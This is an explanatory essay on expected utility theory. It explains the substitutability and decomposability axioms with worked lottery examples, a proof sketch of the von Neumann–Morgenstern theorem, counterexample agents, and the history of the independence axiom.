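# Substitutability and decomposability: the axioms that make equally good prizes interchangeable and only final probabilities matter

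## Lotteries, indifference and the two axioms

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, where an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) has to choose before it knows how things will turn out. According to the theory, a rational agent ranks its options by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences obey a short list of conditions, or axioms, will behave as if it were following this rule.

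Substitutability and decomposability are two of the axioms in the usual textbook list. Under substitutability, if an agent regards two prizes as equally good, replacing one with the other in any gamble doesn't change what the gamble is worth to that agent. Under decomposability, an agent cares only about the final probability of each prize, not about the number or order of the chance steps that lead to it. Much of the disagreement about expected utility concerns one or the other of these axioms, though both look nearly trivial on a first reading.

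### Prizes, lotteries and preferences

A prize is whatever the agent may end up with, and it need not be money. Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook gives as examples the state of a person's health, an award, and rain on the day of a planned outdoor party. *Rational decisions*, a set of slides adapted from Russell and Norvig's slides on artificial intelligence, uses "prize" for what most textbooks call an "outcome".

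A lottery is a list of mutually exclusive prizes with probabilities that sum to one. The lottery [p: a, 1−p: b] yields prize a with probability p and prize b otherwise. For example, a raffle ticket with a 30% chance of winning an apple is the lottery [0.3: apple, 0.7: nothing]. Exactly one prize on the list comes up, so "nothing" must be listed as a prize.

A lottery in this sense can exist without anyone running a game. The owner of an uninsured bicycle, for example, holds a lottery between a stolen bicycle and a safe one. She might take the probability of theft from local records, Bonanno notes, or use a lower figure of her own because she knows she always locks up. In either case, the axioms take the probabilities as given. A sure prize is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that prize.

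In a compound lottery, at least one of the prizes is another lottery, such as a ticket with a 50% chance of winning a ticket for a second draw. A simple lottery has no lotteries among its prizes.

Weak preference, written a ⪰ b, means that the agent considers a at least as good as b. Indifference and strict preference are defined from it. If a ⪰ b and b ⪰ a both hold, the agent is indifferent between a and b, written a ~ b. If only a ⪰ b holds, the agent strictly prefers a to b, written a ≻ b.

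Both axioms concern indifference, the definite judgement that two options are exactly equally good, rather than an inability to decide between them. We can tell indifference from indecision by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo will choose Rome plus ten dollars over Oslo, provided she has any use for the money, while someone who cannot decide between the cities may remain undecided even with the bonus.

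### The six axioms

Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, give the textbook version of the theorem with six axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern arranged their own list differently. Four of the six need only a sentence each:

- **Completeness.** For any two prizes, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent: a ≻ b, or b ≻ a, or a ~ b.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences carry along a chain, so that if a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c, then a ⪰ c.
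- **Monotonicity.** A larger chance of the better prize is better: if a ≻ b and p > q, then [p: a, 1−p: b] ≻ [q: a, 1−q: b].
- **Continuity.** If a ≻ b ≻ c, then at some probability p the middle prize is exactly as good as a gamble between the other two: b ~ [p: a, 1−p: c].

Substitutability and decomposability complete the list.

### Substitutability

In symbols, the axiom runs as follows. If a ~ b, then

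[p: a, p₃: o₃, …, pₖ: oₖ] ~ [p: b, p₃: o₃, …, pₖ: oₖ]

for any further prizes o₃ to oₖ and any probabilities that sum to one. The two lotteries match at every entry except one, where the first has a and the second has b.

Wright (2014), in *Utility Theory*, illustrates substitutability with a person who likes apples and bananas equally. She should be indifferent between a 30% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a banana. If she gets nothing the other 70% of the time, apple ~ banana implies [0.3: apple, 0.7: nothing] ~ [0.3: banana, 0.7: nothing]. The same holds if the other 70% is a pear, a parking fine or a ticket for another draw, as long as it is the same in both lotteries.

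The axiom requires only that the person value the apple and the banana equally overall. The fruits differ in taste and in how long they keep, and she may like each for different reasons.

The axiom also requires the swap to keep the probability the same. If she prefers a banana to nothing, monotonicity and transitivity imply that she strictly prefers a 40% chance of a banana to a 30% chance of an apple.

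The axiom also does not cover prizes that arrive together. A person who likes apples and bananas equally may still prefer one of each to two apples, because a second apple is less enjoyable after the first. This preference doesn't violate the axiom, because "one of each" and "two apples" are different prizes, which the agent can rank as it likes. The prizes within a lottery are mutually exclusive, so an agent whose lottery has an apple at one entry and a banana at another never receives both. Much of the axiom's appeal comes from this exclusivity, since it seems odd for a branch that did not happen to affect how the agent compares the apple with the banana.

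The axiom's name can also cause confusion because consumer theory uses "substitutes" differently. There, two goods are substitutes when a rise in the price of one increases demand for the other, as with butter and margarine. This describes how purchases respond to prices and has little to do with the axiom, which applies when someone is indifferent between two prizes. A shopper can treat margarine as a substitute for butter while strictly preferring butter, and then the axiom does not apply to the pair. It does apply if she is indifferent between a bicycle and a season ticket to the opera, though economists would not class these as substitutes.

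### Decomposability

Consider the compound lottery [0.5: [0.5: a, 0.5: b], 0.5: c]. One coin toss decides between c and a second toss, and the second toss decides between a and b. Drawn as a tree, with the chance of reaching each end on the right:

```
             ┌── 0.5 ── a      0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
  ┌── 0.5 ───┤
  │          └── 0.5 ── b      0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
──┤
  └── 0.5 ── c                 0.5
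```

Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the simple lottery [0.25: a, 0.25: b, 0.5: c]. Decomposability requires the agent to be indifferent between the tree and this simple lottery. The general pattern for a tree of this shape is

[p: a, 1−p: [q: b, 1−q: c]] ~ [p: a, (1−p)q: b, (1−p)(1−q): c].

When the same prize is at the end of more than one branch, its final probability is the sum of the products for those branches. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use the lottery [0.3: a, 0.7: [0.8: b, 0.2: a]]. Prize a can come up in the first stage, with probability 0.3, or in the second, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Its final probability is 0.44, which leaves 0.56 for b.

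Formally, let P(o) be the final probability of prize o in a lottery, found by multiplying along branches and adding over them. Under the axiom, the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give every final prize the same P(o), regardless of the number or order of their steps. For example, [0.5: [0.2: a, 0.8: b], 0.5: b] has a coin toss followed by a one-in-five draw, and [0.2: [0.5: a, 0.5: b], 0.8: b] reverses the order. Both give a with probability 0.1, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though the chance of a being ruled out at the first step is 0.5 in the first lottery and 0.8 in the second.

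Textbooks often call this axiom "no fun in gambling". Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that, all else being equal, the number of times the agent "rolls dice" doesn't affect its preferences. An agent that would pay a dollar to turn the simple lottery above into the two-toss version, for the suspense, violates the axiom. An agent that would pay a dollar to avoid the second toss also violates it, so despite its name, the axiom excludes dread of the process as well as enjoyment of it.

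The label can also wrongly suggest that the axiom forbids caution about risk. Poole and Mackworth, in *Preferences and Utility*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, point out that most people strictly prefer $1,000,000 to the lottery [0.5: $0, 0.5: $2,000,000]. This preference is consistent with decomposability, because the axiom applies only to options that give the same probabilities to the final prizes, and these two options give different ones. If an agent does have a taste for gambling as such, Poole and Mackworth would make it part of the description of the outcomes. That is a substantial step because it changes what counts as the same prize.

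### The wording in different textbooks

These axioms appear under several names and in several strengths. Decomposability is also called "reduction of compound lotteries", and substitutability varies more.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown state substitutability for indifference, as above. Poole and Mackworth state it for weak preference: if a ⪰ b, then [p: a, 1−p: c] ⪰ [p: b, 1−p: c]. That is, replacing a prize with one that is no worse cannot make the lottery worse. The weak preference version implies the indifference version, since a ~ b means that a ⪰ b and b ⪰ a, and the axiom applies in each direction. The indifference version alone does not imply the weak preference version, because it does not apply when the agent strictly prefers one prize to the other. The difference matters little in practice, because all six axioms together yield an expected utility ranking, which satisfies the weak preference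 version too.

Poole and Mackworth also write the axiom for lotteries with only two entries, while Shoham and Leyton-Brown allow any number. With decomposability, the two-entry axiom covers longer lotteries too. If a lottery gives prize a with probability p and has several other prizes, we can group the others into a single inner lottery with probability 1−p. By decomposability, this regrouped lottery is exactly as good as the original. It has two entries, so the two-entry axiom allows b to replace a. Decomposability then lets us split the inner lottery back into its separate prizes.

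Economists more often work with the independence axiom, which concerns whole lotteries. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves the preference between them. That is, for any p above zero, L ⪰ M exactly when [p: L, 1−p: N] ⪰ [p: M, 1−p: N]. "Exactly when" makes this stronger than the weak preference version by itself, which allows a strict preference for L over M to become indifference once both are mixed with N.

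Bonanno's axiom "Independence or substitutability" covers both substitutability and decomposability. His agent ranks only simple lotteries. Replacing a prize with an equally good lottery produces a compound lottery, which Bonanno converts by definition into the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. The axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent between that simple lottery and the original. Because the definition already includes reduction, he has no separate decomposability axiom. He also merges completeness and transitivity into one axiom, so he has four axioms where Shoham and Leyton-Brown have six. It is open to question whether reduction should be true by definition, because an agent that cares about the stages of a lottery would not accept it.

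Just before stating the theorem, Shoham and Leyton-Brown list the axioms that commit a reader to expected utility, but they mistakenly leave out substitutability. The theorem's statement includes it, and the proof depends on it.

### Why a prize may itself be a lottery

All of this requires that a lottery can be used wherever a prize can. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Utility and Foundations*, write this as O = Z ∪ Δ(O), where Z is the set of final prizes and Δ(O) is the set of lotteries over finitely many members of O. O appears on both sides, which they note is "not a typo!" The equation can be read as building O in steps, starting with the final prizes, adding every lottery over them, then adding every lottery over the enlarged set, and so on.

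Decomposability must compare the probabilities of the final prizes in Z only, as Leyton-Brown and Wright do in their own example. Read literally, the axiom compares probabilities for every member of O. If the inner lottery [0.5: a, 0.5: b] is a member of O, the tree drawn earlier selects it with probability 0.5, while the flattened version never selects it. The two lotteries would then differ, and the axiom would no longer equate them.

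Without nested lotteries, decomposability would have very little to compare. Substitutability would lose most of its use as well, because continuity produces indifferences between a prize and a lottery, and the agent has to be able to put the lottery in the prize's place. Suppose a person ranks a mango above a banana and a banana above nothing. Continuity guarantees some gamble on a mango that is exactly as good to her as a banana; say it is [0.6: mango, 0.4: nothing]. She holds a ticket for a 30% chance of a banana. Substitutability lets the gamble replace the banana:

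[0.3: banana, 0.7: nothing] ~ [0.3: [0.6: mango, 0.4: nothing], 0.7: nothing].

Decomposability then reduces the right-hand side to a single lottery. The probability of getting the mango is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the probability of getting nothing is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.82, so her banana ticket is exactly as good as [0.18: mango, 0.82: nothing].

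## How the two axioms lead to expected utility

Trading a 30% chance of a banana for an 18% chance of a mango is a simple example of the method we use to prove the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. We replace every lottery with an equally good gamble between the best prize and the worst. The chance of the best prize in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and we rank lotteries by it.

Wright sketches the proof this way but doesn't say which axiom allows each replacement. Poole and Mackworth name the axioms in *Preferences and Utility* but leave the details as an exercise. The details are short when there are finitely many final prizes.

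### A utility for each prize

By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank the final prizes, so at least one is best and at least one is worst. If the best and the worst are equally good, the agent is indifferent between all the prizes, and we can give every prize a utility of 0. Otherwise, the agent strictly prefers the best to the worst.

Take a prize o that ranks strictly between them. By continuity, there is a probability p at which

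o ~ [p: best, 1−p: worst].

Monotonicity implies that there is only one such p. If o were exactly as good as the gamble at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, the two gambles would be equally good by transitivity, but by monotonicity the 0.7 gamble is strictly better. We can therefore call this probability u(o), the utility of o.

The best prize has utility 1, since decomposability makes it exactly as good as [1: best, 0: worst]. The worst prize has utility 0 for the same reason. Any prize that ties with one of them has the same utility as that prize.

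Poole and Mackworth prove that even without continuity, there is a threshold probability below which the agent prefers o and above which the agent prefers the gamble. Continuity adds only that the agent is indifferent at the threshold. Without continuity, this indifference can fail. Suppose someone prefers two dollars to one dollar and one dollar to death, and refuses any gamble with a chance of death. Her threshold for one dollar is p = 1, where the gamble is two dollars for certain. She prefers that to one dollar, so no gamble between two dollars and death is exactly as good to her as one dollar.

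The utilities come from the agent's choices, not from the sums of money involved. Poole and Mackworth describe a risk-averse agent that needs more than a 73% chance of $1,000,000 before it prefers the gamble to a sure $500,000. If $1,000,000 is the best prize and $0 is the worst, $500,000 has a utility of about 0.73 for this agent. An agent that cared only about the average payout would give it a utility of 0.5.

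### From prizes to lotteries

Now take any lottery L = [p₁: o₁, …, pₖ: oₖ]. By definition, o₁ is exactly as good as the gamble [u(o₁): best, 1−u(o₁): worst]. Substitutability lets that gamble replace o₁ at the same probability without changing how good L is. We can do the same for o₂, then o₃, and so on to the end of the list. Transitivity links these replacements, so

L ~ [p₁: [u(o₁): best, 1−u(o₁): worst], …, pₖ: [u(oₖ): best, 1−u(oₖ): worst]].

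The right-hand side is a compound lottery, but its only final prizes are the best and the worst. Decomposability collapses it into a single gamble. The chance of reaching the best prize through the first branch is p₁ × u(o₁), and adding up the branches gives

U(L) = p₁u(o₁) + … + pₖu(oₖ).

So L ~ [U(L): best, 1−U(L): worst], and U(L) is the expected utility of L.

Expected utility is a weighted sum, although none of the axioms refers to an average. The sum arises because each utility is itself a probability, and decomposability lets us multiply the probabilities along each branch and add the results across branches.

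Monotonicity completes the proof. If U(L) > U(M), the gamble that matches L has a larger chance of the best prize than the gamble that matches M, so the agent strictly prefers L. If U(L) = U(M), both lotteries are exactly as good as the same gamble, so the agent is indifferent between them. So L ⪰ M exactly when U(L) ≥ U(M). If L has other lotteries among its prizes, we can first use decomposability to replace it with a one-stage lottery that has the same final probabilities.

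Conversely, an agent that ranks all lotteries by expected utility obeys all six axioms. Swapping two prizes of equal utility leaves a lottery's expected utility unchanged, as substitutability requires, and expected utility depends only on the final probabilities of the prizes, as decomposability requires. Anyone who rejects either axiom must therefore also reject expected utility as a rule for all lotteries, including compound ones.

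### The proof in numbers

Let a be the best prize, c the worst, and b ~ [0.6: a, 0.4: c], like the mango, nothing and the banana. The utilities are 1 for a, 0.6 for b and 0 for c. Suppose the agent has to choose between

L = [0.3: a, 0.5: b, 0.2: c] and M = [0.1: a, 0.8: b, 0.1: c].

L has the better chance of a, while M has the lower risk of c. Substitutability lets us replace b in each:

L ~ [0.3: a, 0.5: [0.6: a, 0.4: c], 0.2: c]

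M ~ [0.1: a, 0.8: [0.6: a, 0.4: c], 0.1: c].

By decomposability, L is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60 chance of a, and c otherwise. M is exactly as good as one with a 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58 chance of a. By monotonicity, the agent prefers L.

The ranking depends on how good b is. If b were exactly as good as a 70% chance of a, L would be worth 0.65 and M 0.66, so the agent would prefer M. The two lotteries tie when u(b) is two thirds.

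### Scale and zero point

Assigning 1 to the best prize and 0 to the worst is a convention. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant does the same to every expected utility, so the ranking of lotteries doesn't change. Poole and Mackworth suggest a scale from 0 to 100 to avoid confusion with probabilities, or negative numbers when prizes have costs.

No other change is possible. Suppose that v is another assignment of numbers to prizes, and that its expected value also ranks lotteries as the agent does. Since o ~ [u(o): best, 1−u(o): worst], v must give both sides the same value:

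v(o) = u(o)v(best) + (1−u(o))v(worst) = v(worst) + u(o)(v(best) − v(worst)).

So v is u multiplied by the positive number v(best) − v(worst), plus the constant v(worst). Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in the size of a degree and the location of zero.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives an example with holidays, where Paris has utility 1, Rome 0.7 and a remote village 0. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 3.8 and 1. Li mistakenly prints 3.5 for Rome. The error matters because it would make Rome exactly as good as a 62.5% chance of Paris, instead of the original 70%.

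Keeping the prizes in the same order isn't enough either. If we squared the utilities in the example with L and M, a would have 1, b would have 0.36, and c would have 0, so the sure prizes would stay in the same order. But the agent prefers b to a coin toss between a and c, because b's utility of 0.6 is greater than the toss's expected utility of 0.5. The squared numbers would reverse this preference, since 0.36 is less than 0.5.

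### Why neither axiom implies the other

The proof needs both substitutability and decomposability, and neither one follows from the other. To see why, consider an agent that values a two-prize lottery by squaring the chance of the better prize. If x is at least as good as y, then

value of [p: x, 1−p: y] = p² × (value of x) + (1−p²) × (value of y).

This agent is pessimistic, since it treats a 50% chance of the better prize like a 25% chance. Squaring is a simple case of probability weighting, which some economists use to describe how people choose.

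Let a have value 1, b have value 0.64 and c have value 0. Since 0.8² = 0.64, the agent is indifferent between b and [0.8: a, 0.2: c]. A coin toss between a and b has value 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.73. Replacing b with the equally good gamble gives the compound lottery [0.5: a, 0.5: [0.8: a, 0.2: c]]. The final probability of a is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the value of [0.9: a, 0.1: c] is 0.9² = 0.81.

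Substitutability requires the agent to be indifferent between the coin toss and the compound lottery. Decomposability requires it to be indifferent between the compound lottery and [0.9: a, 0.1: c]. If it obeyed both, transitivity would make it indifferent between a lottery worth 0.73 and one worth 0.81, so it must violate at least one of them. If it reduces the compound lottery to final probabilities before applying the squaring rule, it violates substitutability. If it instead folds back, replacing the inner lottery with its certainty equivalent, b, before applying the rule, it violates decomposability.

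| Lottery | Value if the agent reduces first | Value if the agent folds back |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5: a, 0.5: b] | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| [0.5: a, 0.5: [0.8: a, 0.2: c]] | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| [0.9: a, 0.1: c] | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The agent that reduces first obeys decomposability but breaks substitutability, because replacing b with an equally good gamble raises the value from 0.73 to 0.81. The agent that folds back obeys substitutability but breaks decomposability, because it gives different values to two lotteries with the same final probabilities. Economists have developed theories of both kinds of agent.

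Decomposability doesn't follow from the other five axioms, even taken together. To show this, we extend the original rule to lotteries with more than two prizes. One way that agrees with the rule for two prizes is to weight each prize by the squared chance of doing at least that well, minus the squared chance of doing strictly better. With this extension, the agent that folds back obeys every axiom except decomposability. It values a lottery using only the probabilities and values of the entries, so swapping entries of equal value changes nothing, and a larger chance of the better entry always raises the total.

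The agent that reduces first doesn't show whether substitutability is needed as a separate axiom, because it also violates monotonicity when the prizes are lotteries. It values [0.81: a, 0.19: c] at about 0.656, slightly more than b, but it values a coin toss between that gamble and b at about 0.583, less than b alone.

A different rule does settle it. Give each prize a value and a weight, and let the value of a lottery be an average in which each prize counts in proportion to its final probability times its weight. Let a and c have values 1 and 0, each with weight 1, and let b have value 0.5 with weight 2. Then b ~ [0.5: a, 0.5: c], since both are worth 0.5. But a 50% chance of b, with c otherwise, is worth

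(0.5 × 2 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

Replacing b with the equally good gamble leaves a 25% chance of a, which is worth only 1/4. This agent violates substitutability but obeys the other five axioms. It obeys monotonicity even when the prizes are lotteries, because the value of a mixture moves steadily towards the value of the better lottery as that lottery becomes more likely.

Fishburn and Wakker's 1995 history, *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, recounts that the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage mistakenly claimed in 1948 that a weaker condition was enough for expected utility. Under that condition, a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them or worse than both of them. The agent with weighted prizes meets this condition without maximising expected utility. In 1950, Paul Samuelson convinced Savage that the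 theorem needs the full independence axiom.

### Why a single test can miss a violation

The conflict in the squaring rule appeared when the other prize in the lottery was a. If the other prize is c, the agent assigns the same value whether it reduces first or folds back. For example, a 25% chance of b, with c otherwise, is worth 0.25² × 0.64 = 0.04. Replacing b with [0.8: a, 0.2: c] and reducing gives a 20% chance of a, with c otherwise, which is also worth 0.2² = 0.04.

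The result is the same at every probability, because c has value 0 and squares multiply. A chance p of an 0.8 chance of a has the value (0.8p)², and this equals p² × 0.64. When the other prize is a, however, b is the worse prize in the lottery, and its weight is 1−p², which doesn't multiply in this way. If the chance of a is p, exchanging b for the gamble and reducing raises the value by

(0.8 + 0.2p)² − (p² + 0.64(1−p²)) = 0.32p(1−p).

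The gap is zero only when p is 0 or 1, and it is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.81 − 0.73 = 0.08.

A researcher who tested this agent only with "b or nothing" lotteries could run any number of trials and find no violation of either axiom. With a as the other prize, the agent's answer about the two simple lotteries, [0.5: a, 0.5: b] and [0.9: a, 0.1: c], shows that it violates at least one axiom, but not which one. To find that out, the researcher also has to ask about the compound lottery.

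### From indifference to the full independence axiom

The indifference form of substitutability applies only to lotteries that are equally good. The independence axiom also covers strict preferences, and it works in both directions, from preferences between lotteries to preferences between their mixtures and back. Fishburn and Wakker list versions of independence for indifference, weak preference and strict preference, and state that the three are equivalent if preferences also meet suitable ordering and continuity conditions.

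With the six axioms, we can derive the full version from the theorem itself. Mix L and M, each at the same probability p above zero, with a third lottery N. The expected utility of [p: L, 1−p: N] is pU(L) + (1−p)U(N), and M's mixture has the same form. The difference between the two is

p × (U(L) − U(M)).

The comparison no longer depends on N, and since p is positive, the mixtures rank in the same order as L and M. So the indifference form and the other five axioms together imply the full independence axiom.

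Without continuity, this can fail, because the indifference form does not constrain an agent that has no ties. For example, the squaring agent that reduces first could break ties between lotteries of equal value by preferring the one with the smaller chance of c. Under the extended rule, the value of a lottery over a, b and c is 0.36P(a)² + 0.64(1−P(c))². Two lotteries with the same value and the same chance of c must therefore have the same chance of a, and so the same final probabilities. This means the agent is indifferent only between lotteries with the same final probabilities, so it obeys substitutability trivially.

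The agent still violates the independence axiom. It strictly prefers b, at 0.64, to [0.79: a, 0.21: c], at about 0.62. If we mix each of these with an even chance of a, the first becomes [0.5: a, 0.5: b], worth 0.73, and the second becomes [0.895: a, 0.105: c], worth about 0.80, so the preference reverses. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent because its preferences violate continuity, as no gamble between a and c is exactly as good to it as b. The gamble with an 80% chance of a has the same value as b, but the tie-breaker favours b.

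The full independence axiom also makes a separate monotonicity axiom redundant, provided the agent reduces compound lotteries. Li proves this in general. For example, if a ≻ c, then mixing each with a 20% chance of c gives G ≻ c, where G is the gamble [0.8: a, 0.2: c]. G and c can then each be mixed, at 25%, with a 75% chance of G. The first mixture is just G, and the second is [0.25: c, 0.75: G], which reduces to [0.6: a, 0.4: c]. Independence ranks the first above the second, so the agent prefers an 80% chance of a to a 60% chance when the alternative prize is c.

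### How definitions can absorb an axiom

Independence isn't among the axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and Fishburn and Wakker report that its absence caused great confusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had built the condition into their setup by applying probabilities to whole indifference classes, each containing all the lotteries that an agent regards as equally good. A mixture of two classes has a definite meaning only if it doesn't matter which member of each class we put into the mixture, and this requirement is substitutability.

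Norman Dalkey pointed this out in 1949, but few people noticed, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. Jacob Marschak and John Nash had published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, both in the indifference form.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their step with the measurement of mass, where replacing one of two joined objects with another of equal mass leaves the total mass unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker reply that experience has established this for masses but gives no such support to the corresponding principle for lotteries.

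Decomposability can also be built into a definition, as in Bonanno's textbook. Li's 2025 paper proves the theorem in Lean 4, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal argument). Li defines a lottery as a function that assigns each final prize a nonnegative probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. Li then defines a mixture of two lotteries directly by its final probabilities. For instance, mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

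Li describes such a mixture as a two-stage process, but the resulting function contains no information about the stages. A compound lottery and its reduced form are the same mathematical object, and an agent can't prefer an object to itself. Decomposability therefore holds by definition, and Li needs only axioms of order, continuity and independence.

Li assumes independence for strict preference and for indifference, then derives the two-way version. One direction is immediate, since L ⪰ M means the agent either strictly prefers L or is indifferent. For the other direction, suppose the mixture with L is at least as good as the mixture with M, but L is not at least as good as M. By completeness, the agent strictly prefers M to L. Independence for strict preference then implies that the agent strictly prefers the mixture with M to the mixture with L, contradicting the assumption.

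However, the continuity axiom in the paper is too strong. It applies to any lotteries with p ⪰ q ⪰ r and p ≻ r, and it requires some mixture of p and r, with both weights above zero, to be strictly better than q. Since the axiom allows q to be p itself, some mixture of p with the worse lottery r would have to be better than p, which independence rules out. As printed, Li's axioms can therefore be satisfied only by an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from the axioms even if no agent with a strict preference satisfies them. Li's printed test of the axioms on an agent that maximises expected utility covers only independence. The continuity axiom can be repaired by requiring q to rank strictly between p and r and treating ties with p or r separately, as the proof for finitely many prizes does.

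Other computer-checked work also defines lotteries without stages. Parsert, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, written for the Isabelle proof assistant, states independence in the two-way form for mixtures of probability distributions and notes that it is sometimes called substitution. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker–Debreu–Koopmans*, represent a lottery as a non-empty list of prizes, in which a prize's relative frequency serves as its probability. The lists (a, b) and (a, a, b, b) are different objects with the same frequencies, so an agent could in principle rank one above the other, but neither list has stages. A formal proof would need lotteries that keep their stages, such as trees, to state decomposability as an axiom that an agent might break.

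## Whether decomposability is a claim about preferences or a fact about probabilities

When lotteries are defined without stages, as in Li's formal proof, no agent can violate decomposability. Some theorists argue that this definition is correct because multiplying probabilities along branches is ordinary probability theory and requires no axiom about preferences. Their opponents reply that the definition assumes the agent doesn't care about the stages, which is the point in dispute. The founding text of the theory gives some support to both sides.

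### Axiom 3:C:b

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, begin with preferences between events. They assume that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk can also say whether she prefers a cup of coffee to a glass that will contain either tea or milk, each with probability 1/2.

The axioms are about abstract "utilities" u, v, w, not events or lotteries. These utilities are not yet numbers. The axioms use a relation u > v, meaning that u is preferable to v, and an operation αu + (1−α)v, which combines u and v with probabilities α and 1−α. For any two utilities, exactly one of u = v, u > v and u < v holds. There is no separate symbol for indifference, because two equally good options have the same utility.

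One group of axioms is called the "algebra of combining", and it includes axiom 3:C:b:

α(βu + (1−β)v) + (1−α)v = γu + (1−γ)v, where γ = αβ.

On the left, the first step gives v with probability 1−α and otherwise leads to a second step, which gives u with probability β and v with probability 1−β. On the right, a single step gives u with probability αβ and v otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare combining utilities to finding a centre of gravity, where the same equation is simple arithmetic. If u is at 8 on a ruler and v is at 0, equal weights at those points balance at 4. Equal weights at 4 and 0 then balance at 2. A quarter of the weight at 8 and three quarters at 0 also balance at 2.

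When u and v are the utilities of gambles, it is less clear whether 3:C:b is a claim about preferences or a fact about probabilities. In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern call it "the correct arithmetic of accounting for two successive admixtures of v with u", which sounds like a fact about probabilities. But they also write that the axiom may have "a deeper significance", since it comes closer than any of the others to excluding a utility of gambling. A rule of arithmetic could not come close to excluding that, because the rule for multiplying probabilities holds whether or not a person likes gambling.

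The agent from the previous section that squares probabilities and folds back violates 3:C:b. Let v be worth 1 and u be worth 0, with both steps at 50–50. The inner lottery is worth 0.5² = 0.25, so the two-step lottery is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375. The one-step lottery has a 75% chance of v and is worth 0.75² = 0.5625. The agent values the two lotteries differently even though it understands the probabilities.

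Axiom 3:C:b covers only trees where v appears at both steps, but the axioms together imply reduction for trees with three or more prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern show that each utility corresponds to a number, and that the number for a combination is the weighted average of the numbers for its parts. For example, the combinations 0.5(0.5a + 0.5b) + 0.5c and 0.25a + 0.75(⅓b + ⅔c) both have a number equal to a quarter of a's number, plus a quarter of b's, plus half of c's. Different utilities have different numbers, so the two combinations are the same utility.

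### Malinvaud's solution

These axioms leave out substitutability because von Neumann and Morgenstern built it into their use of indifference classes. Malinvaud explained how in a one-page 1952 note in *Econometrica*. Fishburn and Wakker set out the reasoning in modern terms.

C(P) denotes the indifference class that contains the lottery P, so P ~ Q means that C(P) = C(Q). Each abstract utility in the book corresponds to one of these classes, which is why the book needs only an equals sign to express indifference.

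We know how to mix two lotteries, but the axioms require us to mix two classes. The natural method is to take a member of each class, mix the two members, and see which class the result belongs to:

λC(P) + (1−λ)C(Q) = C(λP + (1−λ)Q).

The method works only if the choice of members makes no difference. Suppose P and P′ are in the same class. We could have used P′ in place of P, so the mixture of P′ with Q must be in the same class as the mixture of P with Q. In terms of preferences, if P ~ P′, then

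λP + (1−λ)Q ~ λP′ + (1−λ)Q.

This is substitutability. Anyone who writes αu + (1−α)v for classes has already assumed it.

The same issue comes up whenever we try to calculate with groups of things instead of the things themselves. We can add "odd" to "odd" and get "even", because the sum of two odd numbers is even whichever ones we pick. We can't do the same with "one-digit number", because 2 + 2 has one digit and 7 + 7 has two.

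The squaring agent that reduces first has the second kind of problem. It is indifferent between b and [0.8: a, 0.2: c], so both are in C(b). If we mix C(b) equally with the class of a, the resulting lottery is worth 0.73 when we use b to represent C(b), but 0.81 when we use the gamble. "Half of a's utility and half of b's" therefore has no single meaning for this agent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms cannot even be stated for it.

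They argue for this step only briefly. They assume that an agent can combine imagined events with probabilities, and conclude that "therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". The conclusion doesn't follow without substitutability. Later they call combining a safer assumption than completeness, because anyone who can imagine two situations can also imagine facing one or the other with given probabilities. It is plausible that situations can be combined this way, but that doesn't show that, for given probabilities, the combination's utility depends only on how good each situation is.

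Malinvaud's reading also clarifies 3:C:b. An equation between classes means the agent is indifferent between their members. If the members are lotteries that keep their stages, 3:C:b requires indifference between a two-step lottery and a one-step lottery. This requirement is decomposability. If the members are only lists of final probabilities, the same list appears on both sides, so the equation holds automatically given substitutability.

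### From one hidden axiom to two explicit ones

In a December 1949 memo for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Norman Dalkey noted that reading utilities as indifference classes "would require further axiomatization", and he stated substitutability as the missing axiom. Herman Rubin had already stated a stronger, two-way version for weak preference in a working paper.

Marschak and Nash first published the axiom in papers in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Neither claimed the idea as his own, and Fishburn and Wakker infer from this that Marschak's colleagues already knew the condition was necessary. Marschak also saw a drawback in starting from indifference classes, because people choose between lotteries, not between classes of them.

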